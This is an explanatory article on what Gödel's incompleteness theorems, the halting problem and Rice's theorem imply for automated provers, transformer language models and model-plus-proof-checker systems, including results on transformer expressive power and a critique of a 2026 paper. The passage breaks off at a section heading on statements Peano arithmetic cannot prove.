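# What Gödel's theorems and the halting problem imply for automated provers and language models

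## What did Gödel and Turing prove?

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems I*, that the strongest systems of axioms then in use, and a very wide class of others, leave some questions about whole numbers open. He also showed that such a system cannot prove itself free of contradiction. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer in *On Computable Numbers* and found tasks that no program for it can carry out. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the run will ever stop, though Turing never put it in these words.

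The results bear on artificial intelligence because AI systems are programs. An automated prover searches for proofs from fixed axioms, and a language model is a neural network that generates text. In some systems, a language model proposes a proof and a small checking program accepts or rejects it. Writers have drawn sweeping conclusions from Gödel and Turing, among them that language models will always produce falsehoods, that nobody can verify an AI system's safety, and that human mathematicians can do what no machine can. Each of these arguments depends on exactly what the theorems assume about a system and on whether "every" comes before "some" in their wording.

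Gödel was answering a question posed by David Hilbert. In 1921, Hilbert proposed to put all of mathematics into axiomatic form and then prove that no contradiction could follow from the axioms, as the logician Richard Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*. Hilbert also assumed that the axioms of number theory would settle every question in their language, and asked for a proof. Gödel had set out to contribute to this programme. He announced the first of his theorems at a meeting in Königsberg in September 1930. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, soon sent him a sketch of the second, which Gödel had by then also found.

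### Formal systems, with a small example

A formal system consists of a language with a strict grammar, a set of axioms that a program can list, and rules of inference that a program can check. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The last line of a proof is a theorem. One common rule is modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Whether a step applies the rule correctly depends on the shape of the lines, not their meaning, as *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* explains, so a small program called a proof checker can check it.

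Take a language with the symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition and equality, and the usual logical words. In it S0 is the number 1 and SS0 is 2. Two axioms fix how addition works, for all numbers x and y:

- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)

With ordinary logic as the rules, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes three lines:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the second axiom with S0 for x and 0 for y
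2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the first axiom
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, putting line 2 into line 1

A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if it proves only true statements. It is *complete* if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The little addition system is sound, because both axioms are true of the whole numbers and logical deduction from true statements yields only true statements. It is therefore also consistent, but it is not complete. The axioms cannot prove "S0 = 0", because that statement is false for the whole numbers. They cannot refute it either, because they also hold in a degenerate arithmetic where 0 is the only number and the next number after 0 is 0 itself. Logicians call such a statement *independent* of the system.

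Suppose "S0 = 0" is added as a third axiom. The one-number arithmetic satisfies all three axioms, so the new system is consistent, even though it proves that 1 equals 0. Consistency is therefore weaker than soundness, and many of the detailed conditions in Gödel's theorems are there because of this difference. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, so it is complete but useless.

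A system can unsurprisingly be incomplete because it lacks an axiom. Adding "0 is not the next number after anything" settles the question about S0, and further axioms settle more. Robinson arithmetic, the usual starting point for Gödel's theorem, has seven axioms for successor, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic adds induction, and the set theory ZFC suffices for practically all ordinary mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Gödel found a more radical kind of incompleteness that adding axioms cannot remove. Every consistent extension of Robinson arithmetic is also incomplete, provided that a program can list its axioms.

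Gödel's first incompleteness theorem requires that a program be able to list the axioms, but there can be infinitely many of them. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, describes a formal system as a finite set of axioms, but the theorem also covers Peano arithmetic, which has infinitely many. The theorem fails if the axioms can't be listed. The set of all true statements of arithmetic, taken as axioms, is consistent and complete, but no program can list it. The system must also include both addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of addition alone is complete, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for Euclidean geometry and for the arithmetic of the real numbers.

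### Listing theorems and recognising non-theorems

A program can list every theorem of a formal system by going through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, running the proof checker on each, and printing the last line of every string that passes. The theorems appear in order of the length of their proofs, not their own length, as the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) point out. A very short theorem may therefore take an enormous time to appear. A statement that is not a theorem never appears, but nothing in the list so far distinguishes it from a theorem that has yet to appear.

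A set whose members some program can list in this way is *computably enumerable*. A set is *decidable* if some program, given any candidate, always stops and correctly answers whether it belongs. Every decidable set is computably enumerable, but some computably enumerable sets are not decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this fact the essence of the first incompleteness theorem at its most abstract level. A computably enumerable set is decidable exactly when a second program can list its non-members, because one can then run both programs side by side until the candidate appears in one of the lists.

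Turing observed in 1936 that a complete and consistent system would give us a way to decide which statements are its theorems. If the system proved either A or its negation for each statement A, a machine could list theorems until one of the two appeared. If the negation appeared, consistency would ensure that A is not a theorem. Undecidability results like Turing's therefore lead to incompleteness results like Gödel's. If a system can express a question that has no decision procedure, the system cannot be both complete and free of wrong answers.

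### The halting theorem

We can confirm that a program halts on a given input by running it until it stops, so the halting runs form a computably enumerable set. It is harder to confirm that a program will never halt. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, note that a run which returns exactly to an earlier state will repeat forever, and that this repetition can be detected when it occurs. The hard cases are runs that neither stop nor repeat, such as that of a program that tests larger and larger numbers for a property that no number has.

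The standard proof that no program solves the whole problem has four steps.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always stops, and always answers correctly either "halts" or "runs forever".
2. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so it can serve as an input, even to the program itself. H must therefore give an answer about p running on p's own text.
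3. Write a new program D. Given a text p, D first runs H on the pair (p, p). If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops at once.
4. Run D on its own text. If H answers "halts" for this run, D loops and H was wrong. If H answers "runs forever", D stops and H was wrong again.

The argument assumes only that H is always right, so no such program exists. Extra speed or memory makes no difference, since the proof puts no limit on either.

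This is a *diagonal argument*. Suppose an infinite table lists all programs down the side and their texts along the top, in the same order, and each cell records whether that program halts or loops on that text. The program D does the opposite of each diagonal entry, so it differs from the first program on the first input, from the second on the second, and so on. D therefore cannot be in the table, which is a contradiction because the table contains every program. Georg Cantor had used the same method in the nineteenth century to show that no list contains all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s.

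If H is a real program that always stops but can be wrong, anyone with a copy of it can easily find out what D does when run on its own code. They run H on the pair (D, D), and D does the opposite of H's answer, so H gets this case wrong.

### A true statement that the axioms cannot prove

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* gives the quickest proof of incompleteness from the unsolvability of the halting problem. Suppose a formal system F is sound and complete and can express statements about programs. We could then find out whether any program halts by listing F's theorems until either "it halts" or "it never halts" appears. One of them must appear because F is complete, and it must be true because F is sound. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such F exists. The proof doesn't produce an example of an unprovable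 statement, and it assumes that F is sound, where one would like to assume only that F is consistent.

*Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff, 2019) gives a version that does produce an example. It needs a consistent system F that can verify any finite computation. If a program stops after 5,000 steps, F can prove that it stops, because a proof can list all 5,000 steps and show that each follows from the program's instructions. Even Robinson arithmetic is strong enough.

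A theory of numbers can contain statements about programs because formulas, proofs and programs can all be coded as numbers. Working out such a coding was most of the work in Gödel's 1931 proof. He gave each basic symbol a number (1 for "0", 3 for "the successor of", 5 for "not") and coded a formula whose symbols have the numbers a, b, c and so on as the product 2^a · 3^b · 5^c …, with one prime for each place. Claims about formulas and proofs then become claims about the factors of numbers. Computers have since made this kind of encoding commonplace. Zhang (2026) recalls in *What AI Cannot Solve* that for every program there is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients that has an integer solution exactly when the program halts. The statement "this program never halts" is therefore equivalent to "this equation has no integer solution".

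Let P be a program that takes the text of any program A and searches through all F-proofs, in order of length, for a proof that A never halts when run on its own text. P halts if it finds such a proof and otherwise searches forever. Let G be P running on its own text. G therefore searches for an F-proof that G never halts, and halts if it finds one. This definition is not circular, because P is an ordinary program that we can write in full without referring to G.

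If G halts, it has found an F-proof of "G never halts". But G's run up to that point is a finite computation that F can verify, so F also proves "G halts". F then proves a statement and its negation, which contradicts the assumption that F is consistent. Therefore G never halts. F cannot prove this true statement, because G's search would eventually find any such proof and G would halt.

Oberhoff's example is a version of Gödel's own. The unprovable statement in Gödel's paper is a formula of arithmetic that is true exactly if the system does not prove it. "G never halts" has the same property, because only a proof of that statement could make G halt.

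A sound system F cannot refute the statement by proving "G halts", since G does not halt, but a merely consistent one might. F can prove that G has not halted after any particular number of steps. If it also proved that G halts at some unspecified step, it would have proved a falsehood, but no finite amount of checking would expose a contradiction. To exclude this, Gödel assumed a stronger property called ω-consistency, which means that the system never proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on while also proving that A fails for some number.

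The American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936, and his trick can also be written as a program. Let R be a program that searches the F-proofs in order. R halts if it first finds a proof that R never halts, and enters an endless loop if it first finds a proof that R halts. Suppose F proves one of these two statements. If R first finds a proof that it never halts, it halts after a finite run, which F can verify, so F also proves "R halts". If R first finds a proof that it halts, F can verify that R reaches the loop and that the loop never ends, so F also proves "R never halts". Either way F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore proves neither statement, whether or not it is sound.

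Aaronson's post draws the same conclusion from a relaxed version of the halting problem. The task is to predict whether a program will accept or reject. If the program runs forever, the predictor may give either answer, but it must still stop. Even this is impossible, because any such predictor could be used to build a program Q that takes a program's text, gets the prediction for that program running on its own text, and returns the opposite verdict. Q always stops because the predictor does. When Q runs on its own text, it accepts if the prediction is that it rejects, and rejects if the prediction is that it accepts, so the prediction is wrong. A complete, consistent F would supply such a predictor, so again no such F exists.

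### Why F cannot prove its own consistency

The statement "F is consistent" is also a statement that a program never halts. A system of arithmetic is consistent exactly when it has no proof of 0 = 1. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) notes that a Turing machine that searches for such a proof halts if and only if the system is inconsistent.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from half of the argument about G, the half showing that if F is consistent, then G never halts. This half uses only elementary reasoning about finite strings and finite computations, which F can carry out itself if it has a little more arithmetic than the first theorem requires. So F proves the statement "if F is consistent, then G never halts". If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove "G never halts" by modus ponens. G would then find that proof and halt, F would prove that G halts,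 and F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Other systems can still prove that F is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic in 1936, using a principle that goes beyond arithmetic itself. A proof of F's consistency inside F would not have reassured anyone, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. The result defeated Hilbert's hope of justifying strong mathematical systems by weaker and safer means, because if a strong system cannot prove its own consistency, no part of that system can prove it either. Löb's theorem of 1955 extends the point from consistency to statements within a system about the truth of its own theorems.

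The second theorem is also more sensitive to wording than the first. Suppose that "proof" is redefined, as Rosser's trick suggests, to mean a proof for which no shorter proof of the negation exists. In a consistent system, exactly the ordinary proofs meet this definition. Yet F can easily prove that 0 = 1 has no "proof" in this sense, because 0 ≠ 1 has a short proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the reason why the theorem needs conditions on the formula that expresses provability, beyond its being true of the right statements.

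The theorem also shows that the odd systems Gödel had to exclude exist. If F is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "F is inconsistent". Adding that statement to F as an axiom therefore gives a system that is consistent but proves something false about F.

### What each of them established

The theorem in Gödel's 1931 paper is narrower than the one in today's textbooks. He proved it for a particular system, P, which combines the Peano axioms with the logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and for extensions of P by axioms that a simple mechanical procedure can recognise. He assumed that these systems are ω-consistent. He only sketched a proof of the second theorem. Zach notes that Gödel announced a sequel with a fuller treatment but never wrote it, because other logicians soon accepted the result; Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939.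 In 1936, Rosser replaced ω-consistency with plain consistency in the first theorem. To state that theorem for *every* formal system, logicians also needed a precise definition of a mechanical procedure, and Turing's paper gave them the most convincing one.

Turing's theorems differ slightly from the halting theorem. The machines in his paper are meant to run forever, printing the digits of an infinite binary number. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits, and proved by a diagonal argument that no machine can decide which machines are circle-free. With such a decider, one could list all circle-free machines, flip the nth digit of the nth machine for each n, and so compute a number that no machine on the list computes.

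From this he derived a second result, that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine will ever print the symbol 0. Suppose some machine could. For any machine M, we can make a series of variants, the first replacing M's first 0 with another symbol, the second replacing its first two 0s, and so on. We can then build a testing machine that uses the decider to check M and each variant in turn, and prints 0 as soon as it finds one that never prints 0. M prints infinitely many 0s exactly when the testing machine never prints 0, so applying the decider to the testing machine would determine whether M does. The same method works for 1s, and the two answers together would determine whether M is circle-free.

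Hamkins and Nenu quote eleven passages that credit Turing with the halting theorem, but they find neither the halting problem nor the self-referential proof in his 1936 paper. Stephen Kleene gave that proof in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still consider it fair to say that Turing "essentially" proved the theorem, because the printing problem and the halting problem translate into each other almost word for word, with the printing of a special symbol taking the place of halting.

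Turing used the printing problem to show that no general method can tell whether a given formula of first-order logic is provable. This answered another of Hilbert's questions, the *Entscheidungsproblem*. Turing distinguished his result from Gödel's. Gödel had found particular statements that a particular system neither proves nor refutes, whereas Turing had found a question with infinitely many instances for which no single method gives all the answers. Logicians have used the word "undecidable" for both, and popular accounts mix the two meanings. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel’s Proof Works* (2020), for example, lists both the continuum hypothesis, a single statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and the halting problem as undecidable questions. It is clearer to call a statement *independent* of a named system and to keep *undecidable* for problems with infinitely many cases.

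### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting theorem to nearly every question about what programs compute. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, so two programs that run forever on the same inputs and give the same results on all others either both have it or both lack it. No program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

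"Returns 0 on every input" is a property of this kind. To see why it is undecidable, take any program p and input x, and write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x, and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 on every input if p halts on x, and never returns anything otherwise. Anyone who could decide the property could therefore decide the halting problem. The general proof works the same way. Assume that a program that never returns anything lacks the property (if it doesn't, use the opposite property), pick some program k that has it, and write a program that first runs p on x and then behaves like k.

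Some properties of a program can be decided by reading its text, such as whether it contains fewer than a thousand characters or an instruction to delete a file. Whether the program will ever carry out that instruction depends on how it runs, and is undecidable in general. Some questions about a run are decidable, though. We can decide whether a program stops within a thousand steps on input 0 by running it for a thousand steps. Rice's theorem does not cover this property, because two programs can compute the same results at different speeds.

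### No method for all cases, perhaps a method for each

By the halting theorem, every program that tries to predict halting fails on at least one program and input. Which case it fails on depends on the predictor, and there is no single case on which every predictor fails. For any one program and input, either a predictor that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "runs forever" is right. For any finite collection of cases, some program contains a table with the correct answers.

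A lucky answer without a reason is worth little, and it is more interesting to ask whether someone could justify an answer in each case. The order of the quantifiers is the same for formal systems. Every consistent F of the relevant kind has some independent statement, but no statement is independent of every system, because one can adopt it as an axiom. Sometimes there is good reason to do so. Anyone with grounds for believing that F is consistent has equally good grounds for believing that G never halts. Adding "F is consistent" to F gives a stronger system that proves "G never halts". If the stronger system is consistent, it has its own program G′, and the step needs repeating.

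Turing considered the infinite sequence whose nth digit records whether the nth machine is circle-free. Although no machine computes this sequence, it was possible, as far as he knew, that people could calculate any given number of its digits, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, they would need "an essentially new method" to get further.

The theorems leave open whether such new methods will always be available to people or machines. Zhang applies the same reading to AI systems, saying that the limits concern guarantees over all inputs, or provability within a specified system, and "do not make every individual instance unsolvable". To show that a prover will never settle a particular conjecture, one has to name the prover's axioms and show that the conjecture is independent of them, not just cite Gödel or Turing.

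## Which provers and language models do the theorems cover?

Gödel's first theorem covers every formal system that is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. General-purpose provers meet these conditions if their axioms are consistent. Some specialised provers work in theories with so little arithmetic that the provers can settle every statement in their language. A language model has no axioms, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but a closely related argument applies to the sentences it would certify as true.

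### Listable axioms and consistency

Every real prover has axioms that a program can list. A proof checker must be able to tell whether a line of a proof is an axiom, and if one program can do that, another can list the axioms by testing all strings in turn. William Craig showed in 1953 that if a program can list a theory's axioms, the theory also has a set of axioms that a program can recognise. His method replaces the nth axiom with n copies of itself joined by "and". To test a candidate, a program counts the copies to find n, then compares the repeated statement with the nth axiom on the list. No program can list all the true statements of arithmetic, so nobody could check a proof that used them as axioms.

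A system with inconsistent axioms is complete but useless, because it proves every statement. If it proves both A and not-A, it can infer "A or B" from A for any statement B, and then infer B from "A or B" and not-A.

### How much arithmetic is enough

The arithmetic condition is easy to meet. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) uses Lean, a proof assistant with a small kernel that checks every step, to prove the first theorem for extensions of a very weak theory called R₀. The axioms of R₀ include every true sum and product of particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, and every true inequality, such as 2 ≠ 3. For each number n, there is also an axiom that the numbers below n are exactly 0 through n − 1. R₀ cannot prove that x + y always equals y + x, but it can verify any finite computation, which is all that the argument about the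 program G in the previous section needed.

The second theorem needs a stronger theory, one that can prove general facts about proofs and not just check particular ones. Saitou and Noguchi's version assumes induction for statements of the form "some number has this checkable property". Peano arithmetic, which has induction for all its statements, is more than strong enough.

### Two complete theories

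Presburger's complete theory of the whole numbers with addition alone is now called Presburger arithmetic. A program can decide every statement in it by removing the quantifiers ("there is a y such that", "for every y") one at a time. For example, "there is a y with x = y + y" is equivalent to "x is even", which does not mention y. To express conditions like this, the method adds a symbol for divisibility by each fixed number. When no quantifiers are left, the statement is only about particular numbers, and the program can calculate whether it holds.

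Presburger arithmetic can express 3x as x + x + x, but not the product of two variables, so it cannot be used to state that a number is prime or to describe the run of an arbitrary program. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that for some constant c > 0, every decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n. Software verifiers still use such procedures routinely because questions like whether an array index stays within bounds usually lead to simple statements.

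Tarski's complete theory of the real numbers, the theory of real closed fields, has addition, multiplication and order. His method for deciding its statements also removes quantifiers. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. Gödel's theorem does not apply to this theory, even though it has multiplication and the whole numbers are among the reals, because no formula of the theory singles out the whole numbers. Once its quantifiers are removed, a formula about a single number x consists of polynomial equations and inequalities, so it holds on finitely many points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points. If we add the sine function to the language, we can define the whole numbers as those x for which sin(πx) = 0, and the theory becomes undecidable.

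### What a language model is

*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) describes a trained language model as a fixed function that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A decoding rule then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and runs the function again. The function consists of additions, multiplications and a few other operations on numbers of fixed precision, so any computer with enough memory can calculate it.

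This process has no axioms or rules of inference. A formal system that proves a contradiction proves every sentence, but a model that answers "yes" to a question and "no" to a rewording of it won't necessarily answer "yes" to everything. A model can also print any sentence. It computes each token's probability by raising e to the power of the token's score and dividing by the sum over all tokens, so every token has some chance of coming next. Many deployed systems cut off the least likely tokens, but a user can still ask the model to repeat a given sentence. If printing a sentence counted as proving it, the model would prove every sentence and its negation.

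### The sentences a system would certify

To state a theorem about language models, we first have to define what it means for one to certify a sentence. Suppose a user submits a sentence of arithmetic and asks the system to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". We can say that the system certifies the sentence if it answers "true", though other conventions would also work. The system can be a single model, a model with tools, or a thousand agents working together, as long as one program could simulate all of it.

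1. Let C be the set of all arithmetical sentences that the system would ever certify. C is computably enumerable, because a program can simulate the system on more and more sentences for more and more steps, and print each sentence when the system certifies it.
2. For each program p, there is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when p never halts.
3. Suppose C contains all the true sentences of this kind and none of the false ones. To find out whether p halts, we could run p and list C side by side until either p halts or "p never halts" appears. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.
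4. So if C contains only truths, it omits some true sentence of the form "p never halts".

We can even write down a sentence the system omits by changing the program G to search the system's certificates instead of F-proofs. The argument does not require the system to reason logically or draw conclusions from what it has certified.

This result requires everything in C to be true, and today's language models sometimes certify falsehoods. The requirement is needed because a system that answered "true" to everything would omit no truths. Another version covers systems that make mistakes but avoid contradictions. The statements in C and R₀, together with everything that follows from them logically, form a formal system to which Gödel's theorem applies. If that formal system is consistent, it has an independent statement, and the original system can certify neither that statement nor its negation.

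Random sampling does not let a system avoid this limit. Suppose first that the system never certifies a falsehood, whatever tokens it draws. A program can try all possible draws and list every sentence that the system certifies on any of them. The list again contains only true sentences, so it omits some true sentence, and the system has no chance of certifying that one.

In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro dealt with the harder case, in which some draws lead to errors. They showed that if a machine that tosses coins has a nonzero chance of printing exactly the members of some set, an ordinary program can also list that set. After some finite series of tosses, the machine's chance of success must exceed two thirds. The program takes those tosses as given, simulates all the ways the tossing could continue, and prints an item once more than half of the continuations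 have printed it. Every member of the set passes this test. A non-member fails because only unsuccessful continuations print it, and they make up less than a third of the total.

No program can list all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, so a machine that tosses coins has no chance of doing so either. This result assumes that a program can calculate the coin's bias. If the digits of the bias encoded the answers to the halting problem, a machine could estimate those digits from many tosses. That coin would be an oracle, an outside source of answers that no program can compute.

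### A model paired with a proof checker

In *Thinking Machines* (2025), Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen describe how developers train a language model on theorems paired with formal proofs. The model then generates up to thousands of candidate proofs for each new theorem, and a proof checker picks out the correct ones. Developers can use the checker's error messages to guide further attempts and its verdicts as rewards in training.

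If a system certifies a statement only after Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of it, then even with unlimited time, no language model can certify more statements this way than the exhaustive listing of theorems described in the previous section. If Lean's axioms do not imply a statement, the kernel will reject every proposed proof, however good the model is. If they do imply it, the listing will eventually reach it without a model.

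However, the model greatly affects how long it takes to find a proof. Suppose the shortest proof of a theorem is 200 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^940 strings of that length. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 97 percent, it will write the whole proof about once in 440 attempts.

The kernel's axioms therefore determine which statements have proofs, and the model affects which of those proofs the system finds. Proving that such a system can never settle a conjecture requires proving that the conjecture is independent of Lean's axioms, which are somewhat stronger than ZFC. This assumes that the model cannot change the axioms. Lean allows a file to declare new ones, so developers must make sure that a proposed proof does not assume what it is meant to prove.

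### How much can a transformer compute?

The argument about certified sentences applies to every program, so it covers language models whatever their computing power, although a weak model certifies less. Computing power determines whether a model could carry out an arbitrary proof search by itself, and whether predicting its behaviour can be as hard as the halting problem.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every position use information from other positions. Each pass through the layers produces one token. Because the number of layers does not grow with the input, a single pass can do many computations in parallel but only a few in sequence.

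Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey what follows from this in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If a transformer calculates with a fixed number of bits, a single pass can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. AC⁰ excludes deciding whether most of the input bits are 1s. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, a pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, where circuits may also have gates that take a majority vote. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ excludes basic tasks such as deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a directed network, but nobody has proved it.

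A model becomes more powerful when it writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) and reads them back before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) how this power grows with the number of steps. The following results for transformers with logarithmic precision combine theirs with later ones in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

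| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can solve |

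The proofs for the last two rows have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the new state, the symbol written, and the direction the head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it uses these tokens to compute which symbol the head is reading. It adds up the moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step.

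The first such proof came from Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic, who assumed numbers of unlimited precision and "hard" attention, which considers only the highest-scoring positions. Merrill and Sabharwal needed only logarithmic precision, but they also used an idealised form of attention and made small changes to the standard architecture. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for the smooth attention of real models, provided that the model has information about the distances between tokens. It is not always clear how much precision a proof requires. Kolaitis and Sengupta list this proof under logarithmic precision, while Cui and colleagues list it under unlimited precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) notes that most papers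 do not say how they round numbers, so readers must work it out.

Cui and colleagues object that most of these proofs describe a series of ever larger models rather than a single one, because the proofs let the precision or the context window (the text that the model can read at once) grow with the input. Li and Wang (2025) partly resolved this problem in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. Their construction keeps the number of parameters and the precision fixed, and only the context window grows, along with the formula that encodes distances within it. They showed that a window of length s is equivalent to s cells of a Turing machine's memory, up to a constant factor.

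Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer of fixed precision can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length. Because its numbers are rounded, the codes for positions eventually repeat and small attention weights become zero. Even unlimited precision does not help if the model must prefer the right token by some fixed margin. Changing one digit can change the answer to a calculation, but in a transformer with L layers, changing one token in an input of length n changes the final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

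A fixed model can regain full power with the help of outside memory, and Cui and colleagues show that the result depends on how the surrounding software manages the text:

- If the software replaces a full window with a short summary, the whole system has only a fixed amount of memory. It cannot even check sums of arbitrarily long numbers.
- If the software keeps a long string, shows the model the start of it, deletes the first token and appends the model's output to the end, the system is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input.
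- If the model may append two tokens at a time, the string can grow, and the system can compute anything that a Turing machine can, as Dale Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024.

Schuurmans argued in 2023 that a fixed model with a memory it can read and write is also as powerful as a Turing machine. He supported this with experiments in which a real model carried out each elementary operation of a Turing-complete language. Qiao and colleagues proved a similar result for a transformer that runs in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools. As Cui and colleagues point out, a model with access to a programming language also has the power of a Turing machine, but that power comes entirely from the language.

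Qiao and colleagues tested language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. Each model answered once in one go and once step by step. In the step-by-step version, software stored each intermediate result. At 30 operations, this raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes lowered accuracy, because a mistake in any step makes the final answer wrong. These models are small by the standards of late 2026. The experiment shows that external memory helps them with long calculations, but it doesn't show that they are Turing-complete.

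The theorems in this field show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Qiu, Xu and colleagues constructed a single transformer that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program (*Ask, and it shall be given*, 2024), and they note that their result has the same limitation.

### Can a finite system discover its own limits?

Buono (2026) claims in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that no finite system of symbols and rules can originate the theorem that states the system's own limits, although it could understand the theorem if someone else supplied it. Buono concludes that when an AI system describes its own fundamental limits, the description must have come from outside the system. The main theorem assumes that the system is consistent and expressive enough to code statements about itself as numbers.

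The paper contains two different statements of a system's limits. One is that there is a term to which none of the system's rules applies. Any system with at least the arithmetic of R₀ can prove this once the rules are coded as numbers. There are finitely many rules, so checking that none applies to a given term is a finite computation, which even R₀ can verify. Buono argues that the system cannot derive the statement because its rules act on terms and cannot inspect the set of rules, but the coding makes the rules open to inspection too.

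The other is a Gödel sentence, and Buono acknowledges that the standard Gödelian argument would also show that the system cannot prove it. This is correct, but it is Gödel's theorem, which says that a system F does not prove its Gödel sentence *if F is consistent*. F can prove this conditional statement, provided it has a modest amount of induction, as the previous section showed for the sentence "G never halts", but F cannot prove that it is consistent.

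Natarajan Shankar produced the first machine-checked proof of one of Gödel's theorems in 1986. Later proofs left gaps for the second theorem. According to Saitou and Noguchi, Russell O'Connor assumed some of the necessary facts as axioms, and Lawrence Paulson worked with finite sets instead of arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi completed proofs of both theorems in Lean in September 2024, without any AI-generated code. Lean's kernel accepted their proofs, which cover every arithmetical theory that meets the theorems' conditions. If Lean's own axioms prove no false statement that a program halts, then all the arithmetical statements they prove form one such theory, so the result applies to Lean itself.

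People wrote these proofs, and Buono allows that a finite system can check a theorem about its own limits once it is given the theorem. But a system that can check a proof can also find it, because a blind search that checks each candidate with the kernel will eventually reach it. The search would take absurdly long, but Buono's claim is about what is possible in principle.

Buono's argument wrongly concludes that derivability is decidable from the fact that a program can enumerate all derivations. Enumerating the theorems does not determine which statements are not theorems, and no program can determine this for a consistent system with enough arithmetic. Another theorem in the paper drops the requirement of expressive power. Its proof assumes that a system which represents itself must contain an infinite series of representations, but a program can contain a complete description of itself,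 and Gödel's coding lets a formula of arithmetic describe arithmetic's own proofs.

In an appendix, Buono models a language model as a table with one rule for each possible context, and concedes that such a system may contradict itself across prompts and may not be expressive enough for the theorem. It certainly isn't expressive enough, because a finite table for texts of limited length can produce only finitely many strings. Buono then combines the model with a proof checker by pooling their rules, but this would make anything the model wrote count as derived, including contradictions. A checker instead filters the model's output. Buono also concludes that retraining the model would give the combined system a new undecidable statement. But with Lean's kernel as the filter, the undecidable statements are those independent of Lean's axioms, so changing the model does not change them.

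## Do provers meet statements that their axioms cannot settle?

They do. If Lean's axioms are consistent, a system that certifies only what Lean's kernel accepts can never prove their consistency or settle the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Logicians know many other independent statements, and some look like ordinary mathematics. However, nobody has shown that ZFC leaves any famous conjecture about whole numbers open, and in 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

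### Statements that Peano arithmetic cannot prove

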